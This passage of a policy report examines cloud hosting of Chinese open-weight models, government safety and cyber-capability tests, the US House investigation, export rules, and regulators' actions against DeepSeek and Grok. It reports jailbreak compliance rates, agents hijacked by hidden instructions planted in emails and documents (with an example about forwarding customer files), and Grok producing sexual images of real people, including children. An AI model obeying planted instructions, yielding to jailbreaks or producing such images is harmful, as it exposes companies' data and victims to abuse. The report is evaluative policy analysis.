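That last result is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025. He said Microsoft had changed the model itself to remove "harmful side effects", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. He may have meant a separate version that Microsoft had retrained. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes further training of R1 on 110,000 examples about safety and refusals and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 had shown bias.

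Microsoft tested the retrained model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 had refused to discuss, and on 320 harmful requests. The retrained model gave fewer harmful answers than R1 and apparently answered 99.3 percent of the prompts on the refused topics. (Microsoft's summary says "blocked", which makes sense only as a slip for "unblocked".) A host can therefore change a foreign model's behaviour substantially and publish how it did so.

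However, customers who chose DeepSeek's own versions did not get these changes. In June 2025 Microsoft began selling an updated R1, R1-0528. *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2025) said the model had gone through Azure's safety evaluations but advised customers to test it independently. Researchers had found that it scored about the same as the first R1 on safety and jailbreak tests, and below other models. This announcement was more useful to customers than the January one because it told them about these weaknesses.

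The AWS catalogue now includes models from five Chinese developers, though AWS's *DeepSeek-R1*, a page for its European cloud, gives 30 March 2027 as R1's retirement date. Microsoft's catalogue has a page for R1-0528, and NVIDIA lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Risks that stay with the model

AWS does not share Bedrock customers' prompts or answers with DeepSeek, and the model weights cannot send data to their developer by themselves. The Stack therefore called concerns about sending data to China "moot" for models on American cloud servers. According to IANS, the House committees investigating Chinese models agreed in November 2026 that American hosting substantially reduces this risk.

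Microsoft made the same distinction in its own policy. Smith told the senators that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, partly because of data security, although Microsoft was selling the model on Azure. The app sends conversations to DeepSeek, while Azure keeps them on Microsoft's machines. Smith also worried that propaganda could affect DeepSeek's answers, and hosting the model on Azure does not reduce that risk.

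| Risk | Does American hosting help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to the developer in China | Yes, greatly | Checks on what the host's software sends out |
| The developer withdraws the model or changes its terms | For copies that a company already has, but not for later versions | A tested replacement |
| Politically slanted answers or refusals | No | Testing and retraining |
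| Help with crime or cyberattacks | No | The host's filters and checks on customers |
| Insecure code | No | Reviewing and scanning the code before use |
| Obedience to an attacker's hidden instructions | No | Limits on what the model may read, send or delete |

The last row concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker might send a company a message containing a hidden instruction to forward its customer files. If the agent follows the instruction, the files leave an American server that the developer in China never had access to, and they may go to a criminal with no connection to China.

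### Government tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. CAISI tested the model without a cloud company's filters.

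Those numbers are a poor guide to the Chinese models that companies choose today. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier.

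CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the last three with their outer safeguards turned off to measure their full ability.

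GLM-5.2's own safeguards were uneven. It refused most of the 30 cyberattack requests in which CAISI stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no criminal purpose. A security company might legitimately ask for the same help, so it is hard to determine from the request alone whether the model should refuse. A host that knows its customers is better placed to judge. GLM-5.2 also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

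GLM-5.2 did much better against hidden instructions. CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and none took control of an agent running on the model. Attacks that CAISI's software adapted to GLM-5.2 needed more attempts to succeed than they did against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. A company that avoided GLM-5.2 because of DeepSeek's 2025 results would have misjudged this risk.

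The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

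The institutes also had K3 attempt an attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company would be harder to break into.

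These gaps may also be shrinking. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the pattern holds, once a closed model gains a dangerous ability, hosts will have only a few months to prepare before an open-weight model matches it.

In August Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model during that time. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change or resell them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable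 hacking models. A cloud company could require the same of its GLM-5.3 customers, but a determined attacker could bypass the cloud company by downloading the model.

In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier considered too dangerous for general release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner in the investigation, NIST called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

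### Whether hosts publish comparable tests

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on any cloud company's service, and it warned that tests on those services might give different results, especially for safeguards. A host may add a filter, change the model's hidden instructions or serve a more compressed version. Bedrock customers therefore need AWS, or someone else, to test GLM-5.2 as Bedrock serves it.

Among the large cloud companies, Microsoft comes closest to publishing such tests. Its *Model benchmarks* describes safety rankings based on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and scores each model by the percentage of requests that get a harmful answer. Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing, objects that Microsoft sends the requests without attempting a jailbreak. A model that refuses plain requests but is vulnerable to well-known jailbreaks could therefore rank well. The first R1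 was vulnerable to jailbreaks in PointGuard's tests, at least when customers turned off the filter.

NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* lists 20 benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking in subjects such as mathematics, coding and web search. None tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

Ubicloud, a smaller cloud company, has gone further in some ways. It tested DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and an American open-weight model in areas including resistance to hidden instructions, protection of secret data and faithfulness to source documents. It left out prompts that a provider's filter had blocked, so that the filter would not make the model look safer. On standard benchmarks, it found that the open models matched the leading closed model in its comparison. Its scores don't cover hacking ability, where CAISI and AISI found the most worrying changes.

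None of these publications gives customers test results for hacking, hijacking and refusals on one model, with comparisons and margins of error, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does. Large hosts have the computers and staff to run such tests. They could run the public tests on both the bare model and the service that customers buy, and publish both results. The difference would show how much protection a customer loses by turning off the filter.

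### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. They questioned Airbnb and Anysphere first and DoorDash in July, and received documents and briefings from all three. They published a 50-page report on 20 November, with a classified annex. Both chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans. Bot Mutiny, which read about the first 20 pages, found no allegation there that any of the companies had broken the law.

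Airbnb uses one customised version of Qwen in its assistant for guests and property hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. A bad summary could affect how an employee handles a complaint, and the customer would probably never know that a model had written the summary. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved American service providers.

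DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. This threshold is low for a large company, so the figure of 25 is better evidence of wide experimentation than of dependence on these models. One model was built into a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. DoorDash said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

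Airbnb and DoorDash knew which models they were using. Cursor's case is different because its maker, Anysphere, sold Composer 2 to other businesses without telling them that it was built on a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. This became public only after an outside developer identified the base model. Until then, a software company that wrote code with Composer 2 could not have considered the risks of using a Chinese model.

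The committees found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a downloaded model may never be run, while Airbnb can serve millions of customers from one copy. Spending is no better a measure, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. As a result, nobody has a reliable count of how many American products depend on these models.

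Some of the committees' other evidence is less relevant to the risk to users. A Chinese military tender in July required DeepSeek's model for a cyber training centre, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers. The committees pointed out that some American companies use the same model families. The military's demand shows that it finds the models useful, but not that a copy on an American server will misbehave. The committees' accusation that Chinese developers copied American models is also more about the developers' conduct than the models' safety.

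The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models in American clouds and products to that of Huawei and ZTE's cheap network equipment, which small American phone companies kept adopting after a congressional intelligence committee warned about it in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a renamed model inside another product is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

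DoorDash's answers support only part of this comparison. The company could replace most of its Chinese models in hardly any time, whereas replacing a phone network means sending people to every tower. But DoorDash knew where its models were, and a company with a Chinese model hidden inside software from several suppliers might spend longer finding it than replacing it.

Companies that use these models also depend on the Chinese developers for future versions. Moonshot already requires large commercial hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate an agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A company could keep running the version it has, but it might not get corrections or improvements. Switching to a closed American model would create a similar dependence, because its developer can raise prices or withdraw a version.

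### An ingredient list for AI

The committees made 12 recommendations, including a national effort to build American open-weight models and regular government testing of Chinese ones. They also want a standard for recording a model's provenance (who made it and what later companies changed) and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components. Many software suppliers already give customers such lists, so that when someone finds a flaw in a common component, each customer can check whether it has that component.

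An entry for Composer 2 might name Kimi K2.5 as the base model and Moonshot as its developer, describe Anysphere's two rounds of further training, and list Fireworks, Baseten and Together as hosts. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.5, a Cursor customer could see that Composer 2 might be affected without waiting for Moonshot, the hosts and Anysphere to pass on a warning.

The list would also help companies that use Qwen without any contact with Alibaba. A public warning would work much better if these companies and their customers had a record of the model they use. The record would need to include the exact version and any later training, because a flaw in one version of Qwen may not exist in another.

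Such a list can still be incomplete or wrong. Anysphere knew what Composer 2 contained and left Moonshot out of its announcement. A supplier further down the chain might repeat a false name without realising it. Investigators who have two sets of weights can compare them for signs that one came from the other, but customers who use a model over the internet never see its weights. A provenance standard would therefore need some way of checking suppliers' claims, or a penalty for false ones.

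The committees would ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. They would also ban them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Airbnb could apparently keep using Qwen for customer service. This is consistent with the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), in which the chairmen called for tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk uses.

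A ban of this kind depends on a list of the models in each product, because a federal contractor cannot promise to avoid Chinese models if it doesn't know which models its coding tools use. The government has had trouble with this itself. Reuters reported in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

The ban also needs a rule for models that Americans have retrained. Microsoft's version of R1 behaves differently from the original on the subjects that worry Congress, but nearly all of its weights came from DeepSeek's training. Counting such versions as Chinese would give companies less reason to improve them for federal work, but exempting them might let a contractor escape the ban with a small amount of retraining. A requirement to test the finished model for the risks that justify the ban would be harder to evade than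 a rule based on how much the model had been changed.

### Disclosure on company websites

The Trump administration is considering a lighter measure that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to three people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The Treasury and the White House science office have both discussed the plan. As of 20 November, it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule.

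The aim is to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Moolenaar welcomed the idea and said that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own computers. The Chinese embassy replied that Beijing opposes turning trade and technology into political issues.

A notice on Airbnb's website that the company uses Qwen would not by itself show guests which version answers their questions, who tested it, or whether a person checks its decisions. A bill of materials is more useful to business customers because it lists the version, which they can look up after an incident. Members of the public have no contract under which to request a bill of materials, so the website notice would help them more.

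A notice that gives only the model's name could also put honest companies at a disadvantage. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own systems. Its notice would look the same as one from a company that uses Qwen without changing or testing it. Requiring companies to also describe their hosting, changes and tests would fix this and give them a reason to do the tests.

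### What the Entity List forbids

Zhipu has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. The list names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with certain goods, software and technology without a licence. The list generally does not forbid Americans to obtain things from these organisations.

| What an American host does | Does Zhipu's listing forbid it? |
|---|---|
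| Downloads GLM's published weights | No |
| Runs GLM or sells access to it | No, if Zhipu receives nothing that the rules control |
| Pays Zhipu for a model licence | Generally not, since a payment alone is not an export of goods, software or technology |
| Sends Zhipu chips, private software or unpublished technical information | Yes, without a licence, if the export rules cover the item |
| Sends Zhipu a private analysis of a flaw in GLM | Possibly, depending on the information |

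AWS can therefore offer GLM on Bedrock although Zhipu is on the list. The last row matters more for safety. A host that finds a serious flaw would normally tell the developer privately, giving it time to prepare a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. With Zhipu, the host might need a lawyer, and perhaps a licence, before sending the technical details. The export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, so the host could publish its analysis instead, but then attackers could read it too. The Commerce Department could help by stating that American hosts may report safety flaws to listed developers.

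Treasury sanctions would be a much stronger measure. The strictest kind bars Americans from nearly all dealings with a company, including payments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property from American models. Even under such sanctions, it might be unclear whether an American company that ran weights it had downloaded earlier was dealing with the developer.

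### Cost, alternatives and country of origin

Companies choose Chinese models because they cost less than closed American models, perform well enough for many jobs, and can be modified in ways that closed models cannot. The chairmen accepted these reasons in their letter to DoorDash and added that companies also wanted to avoid depending on a few closed developers. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, businesses can use open-weight models to study code and security reports that cannot easily leave their own systems, but they must handle access controls, monitoring and testing themselves.

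American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models. A company told to stop using Qwen would therefore often have to accept a weaker model or pay more for a closed one.

The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* made a similar point in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), quoting Chinese experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the chairmen's own findings support the point about cost. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, drew a different conclusion from the same facts, telling Smalley (2026) in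 *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies that look mainly at cost will "ignore security and safety issues". Montgomery's concern is a good argument for making hosts and their customers test models from any country.

A model's country of origin is a weak measure of how it behaves. Hidden instructions easily redirected R1-0528, while none of the public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. Anyone with the weights can also train an American open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A hospital or bank would learn more by testing the version it plans to use than by asking where the developer is based.

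A model's origin can still help testers decide what to check. Knowing that a model is Chinese, for example, could lead them to test whether it writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that are sensitive in China, which few people would think to check in an American model. Origin also matters when testing misses a problem, because an American court could order Nvidia to hand over Nemotron's training records but would have little power to make Zhipu hand over GLM's.

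## DeepSeek and Grok: regulators turn to app stores and hosts

People who use DeepSeek's own app send their conversations to servers in China, unlike those who use its models on an American cloud. When the app became popular in January 2025, data protection regulators in Europe and Asia demanded changes from DeepSeek, which had no office in the European Union. One regulator eventually turned to Apple and Google, whose app stores distributed the app.

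### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

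The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January 2025, the Italian regulator, the Garante, found that the DeepSeek app was gone from both app stores, but that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italians. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also found, among other breaches, that DeepSeek had not answered the regulator's main questions, had published its privacy policy only in English, and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

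Italy's order was addressed to two DeepSeek companies in China. It required nothing of Apple, Google or Italian internet providers, and the app was missing from the app stores only because DeepSeek had withdrawn it. Disobeying the order can lead to fines and a criminal penalty, but Italy would have to enforce them against companies in Hangzhou and Beijing.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later. OpenAI had reacted very differently when the Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023. It improved its privacy notices and let people opt out of having their data used for training, and the regulator lifted the ban within weeks.

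### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also had doubts about DeepSeek's handling of data, but it began by recommending that the company suspend the app voluntarily. DeepSeek agreed, the app was removed from the Korean versions of both stores on the evening of 15 February, and the company promised to work with the regulator before relaunching it, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek’s AI apps due to privacy concerns*.

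The suspension stopped only new downloads. People could still use the website, or the app if they had already installed it. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reported that the regulator asked these users not to put personal information in their prompts.

On 24 April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission when it launched. Some of the prompts went to Volcano, a Chinese cloud company. DeepSeek had also said that it did not collect data from children under 14, but it never checked users' ages. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) lists the regulator's recommendations, which included deleting the prompts sent to Volcano and appointing a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, they would have the force of a correction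 order under Korean law, and the company would have to report on its progress.

The regulator let DeepSeek decide when to bring the app back, and the app returned on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean but accepted only some of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The regulator evidently considered the case a success, since it presented its findings that November in the final of a competition for good public administration (Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*).

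DeepSeek made changes for South Korea within about ten weeks, while the Italian ban remained. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's interest in each market. Korea's softer approach may also have helped, but OpenAI cooperated after Italy banned it just as abruptly as it banned DeepSeek. The more important difference is probably that OpenAI wanted Italian customers, while DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it didn't.

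### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, gave DeepSeek three options: withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

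Under Article 16, anyone can notify a company that it is hosting illegal content, and the company must then review the notice and decide what to do. Kamp was therefore requesting a decision, not ordering the app's removal. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) argued that DeepSeek was breaking Article 46 of the GDPR, which requires safeguards when data goes to a country, such as China, whose laws the EU has not recognised as adequate. Kamp said that the Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no effective way to enforce their rights in China.

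A notice can still put a store under legal pressure. A company that hosts other people's content is normally not liable for it, but it can lose this protection if it learns of something illegal and fails to act quickly. A notice can remove the protection only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

DeepSeek's breach is not easy to recognise. Christakis and Raj question whether some regulators applied the transfer rules correctly, because users of the app give their data directly to a Chinese company. The EU's data protection authorities hold that people who send their own data abroad are not legally making a "transfer". Kamp may have a good answer to this objection, since DeepSeek also passes the data to other companies in China that process it. The Italian regulator had treated storage in China as a breach of a different article, on security.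 Apple and Google would have had to decide a legal question that two regulators had approached differently.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices could turn app stores into "quasi-judicial arbiters" of data protection disputes. It adds that a non-binding notice could make an app illegal in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another.

Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published its decision. The DSA requires them to tell the commissioner what they decided, but a store that rejects a notice does not have to tell the public.

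DeepSeek had appointed an EU representative under the GDPR in late May, a month before Kamp wrote to the stores. A local representative can receive a regulator's letters but cannot stop servers in China from storing data. Christakis and Raj credit regulators with keeping DeepSeek's market share low in the West, though distrust of Chinese services and strong American competitors may explain much of the low share. Worldwide, downloads rose 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release.

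### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an American developer in the same corporate group as the social network X. In late 2025 and early January 2026, X users found that Grok would undress people, including children, in ordinary photographs on request. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 sexual images of children appeared on X.

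India sent X a formal notice demanding that it stop the images, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Both countries restored access within about a month, after X promised new safeguards. A block also stops harmless uses, and people can get around it with a VPN. But Indonesia and Malaysia could impose theirs without xAI's cooperation or a long investigation.

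The British investigation has been much slower. Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, opened it on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in Britain from illegal content. Three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. But in June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit fakes still on Grok's platform.

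By October, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. It had also narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of complaints, after X changed its age checks to consistently block pornography for children and unverified users, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Before finding against X, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

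Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI, which developed Grok. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* attributes the exclusion to the limits of the Online Safety Act, which was written mainly for services where people share content or search for it. The Act applies to Grok mainly because X built it into a social network, so a picture that someone makes in the separate Grok app and never posts on X may fall outside the investigation.

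The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January under the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. X had published three risk assessment reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This seems right for the version that users call up in a public reply, since X publishes the resulting picture.

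That investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December 2026. The same week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones. Grok's failures were obvious. According to internal documents she cites, its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

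### What the stores and clouds did about Grok

On 9 January three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X had dealt with the images. They relied on the stores' own rules, not on any law that required removal. Both apps stayed in the stores that month.

The stores could fairly easily have justified removing the Grok app, but removing X to stop one feature would also have cut new users off from a social network people use for news and politics. They could have given X a short deadline to disable image editing and threatened to remove the app if X missed it. This would have been closer to the Korean approach to DeepSeek.

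Microsoft and Oracle had been selling access to Grok language models through their clouds since 2025, and neither is publicly known to have withdrawn them because of the images. Withdrawal would have put some commercial pressure on xAI but would not have stopped the abuse, which happened on X and in xAI's own apps. Cloud customers still had reason to ask whether a developer with such a small safety team had tested its other models properly.

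### What removing an app can stop

The table shows how little of the access to a model a store controls.

| Way of reaching the model | Effect of removing the app from a store | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| The app, for a new user | Stops ordinary downloads in that country | The store |
| The app, already installed | It keeps working but usually gets no more updates | The developer, or internet providers by blocking its servers |
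| The developer's website | None | The developer, or internet providers |
| The developer's API | None | The developer |
| Downloaded weights | None | Only the person who holds the copy |
| The same model on another host | None | That host |

Whether these gaps matter depends on the harm regulators want to prevent. They objected to DeepSeek's app because of what happened to users' data. People who run R1 on an American cloud or a laptop do not send data to DeepSeek, so removing the app does not need to affect them. The website is a more serious gap because it sends prompts to the same company as the app.

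The harm from Grok came from the model's output, and xAI ran the model on its own servers. It could have changed the image feature for every user at once, without updating the app. Removing Grok from the app stores would have worked mainly by pressuring xAI to make that change. The threat of removal is much weaker against a developer that has published its model's weights, because the developer cannot change the copies people already have, even if the Commission tells it to recall the model.

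Removing an app from a store can even do some harm. People who keep the old version may miss security fixes, and new users may download an altered copy from a source that vets apps less carefully than Apple or Google.

### How model repositories handle complaints

Model repositories face the same choice as app stores, but they host the model itself. Hugging Face needed a policy after the removal of the 4chan model in 2022. Gorwa and Veale, whose cases run to about the start of 2024, report that by June 2023 its staff were considering where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

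Without removing a model, a repository's staff can switch off the demonstration on its page, require people to log in, or make them accept a contract before downloading. These measures discourage casual misuse while leaving the model available to researchers. They do little to stop a determined person, especially as repositories do not usually check the contact details people give.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could make a synthetic Xi Jinping sing. The stated reason was that one component's licence forbade political use. Hugging Face later said the rights holder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure behind the request. The licence, written by an unknown programmer, gave Hugging Face a reason to remove the model worldwide, although many people outside China would regard the model as ordinary satire. In 2021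 a Beijing industry association had asked GitHub to remove similar Xi voice tools, saying they broke Chinese law, and GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide.

Removal can also fail to keep a program or model out of circulation. In 2019 GitHub quickly took down copies of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women, but several copies were on the site in the autumn of 2023. When Civitai, a repository for image models, tightened its policy on pictures of real people, one user responded by spending an hour downloading all the celebrity models they had saved. Civitai later offered private storage so that members could keep models that had been deleted from the site.

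### Host or distributor

Gorwa and Veale warn that imposing the AI Act's distributor duties on repositories to make them more careful would cause a "head-on collision" with the rules on hosting. A distributor must check a product before supplying it, whereas a company that stores users' uploads has no general duty to look for illegal material and becomes responsible only if it knows of a specific item and leaves it up. Hugging Face held more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. If it had to check each one, it would probably have to stop accepting uploads from strangers, which would hurt university groups and hobbyists far more than large companies such as Alibaba.

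The final AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules for hosts unchanged, so a repository can probably rely on them for models it knew nothing about. The conflict between those rules and the AI Act's duties for distributors is also limited, because the duties cover only high-risk systems and most uploads are models without a specified use. Product safety authorities can still order a takedown and require a repository to cooperate.

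This protection should not extend to a company that chooses a model and sells it. AWS selected Qwen, runs it and lists itself as the seller, so it could hardly claim that a user had uploaded it. Hugging Face's position is mixed because it can see and control much more when it rents out the computers that run a model than when it only stores the files.

For AI models, another weakness of the DSA is that its strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is above this threshold, but GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Counting a repository's visitors greatly understates its reach, because one developer who downloads a model may build an app for millions of people.

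### Quick removal and its risks

The case for quick removal is strongest when a harm grows by the hour and is clearly illegal, as with sexual images of children. The British and EU investigations of X have each lasted more than ten months, and a child whose picture is circulating cannot wait for the final decision. Vergnolle similarly argues that regulators will struggle with disputed kinds of harm if they cannot act on one whose illegality is hardly in doubt.

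A company that risks liability for leaving something up, and nothing for taking it down, may remove too much. In October 2020 the American recording industry demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, saying it broke copy protection. GitHub complied. After a public outcry, which most developers who receive such a demand don't get, GitHub took legal advice, concluded that the tool did not break copy protection, and restored it. It then set up a $1 million defence fund for developers in the same position.

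Private companies also have their own interests when they decide what to remove. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed research code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software. Hacking groups were already using the flaws, so GitHub had a legitimate security reason to remove the code, but security researchers were bound to suspect that it was protecting its owner. The Berlin regulator's notice put Google in a similar position, because the regulator was asking it to decide whether a competitor to its own chatbot, Gemini, was illegal. Governments can also exploit companies' power to remove software. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department demanded it, although no court had ruled that the app was unlawful.

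A store or repository should immediately remove obviously illegal material, such as Grok's pictures of children. If disabling a feature is the only way to stop new pictures, the store should first demand that the developer disable it. When legality is disputed, as with DeepSeek's data transfers, a regulator or court should decide and then order the store to act, so that the developer can appeal the decision.

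Britain's Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom ask a court to order app stores and internet providers to restrict access to a service that breaks the rules. The court can make an interim order when the risk of harm is too serious to wait. It must consider whether the order is proportionate, which would include its effect on people who use the service lawfully. Such an order could have restricted access to both the app and the website of a developer that ignored Ofcom, but not to a model on someone's laptop.

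## Licensed local sellers of American models

Unlike DeepSeek in Italy, American developers usually want foreign customers. In several countries they have licensed a local company to find and support them. When the model fails, how much that company can do depends mostly on whether it also runs the model.

### Samsung SDS in South Korea

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, announced on 23 December 2025 that it would be the first Korean company to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot service for businesses. Samsung SDS helps customers adopt the service and sells them consulting and security services. It also builds and operates applications that use OpenAI's models through an API.

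By March 2026 Samsung SDS had more than ten business customers, including the metals producer Korea Zinc and the travel agency Hanatour. It later gained the right to resell ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, and sought an agreement with Korea National Open University, which has about 90,000 students and staff.

OpenAI almost certainly runs the model, since it keeps the weights private and ChatGPT is its own service. Samsung SDS promises universities that nobody will train AI on their users' data, but it does not disclose in its announcements where the conversations are stored or whether its own staff can read them. OpenAI began offering business customers storage in South Korea and Japan in May 2025, but the model may run elsewhere even when conversations are stored in those countries.

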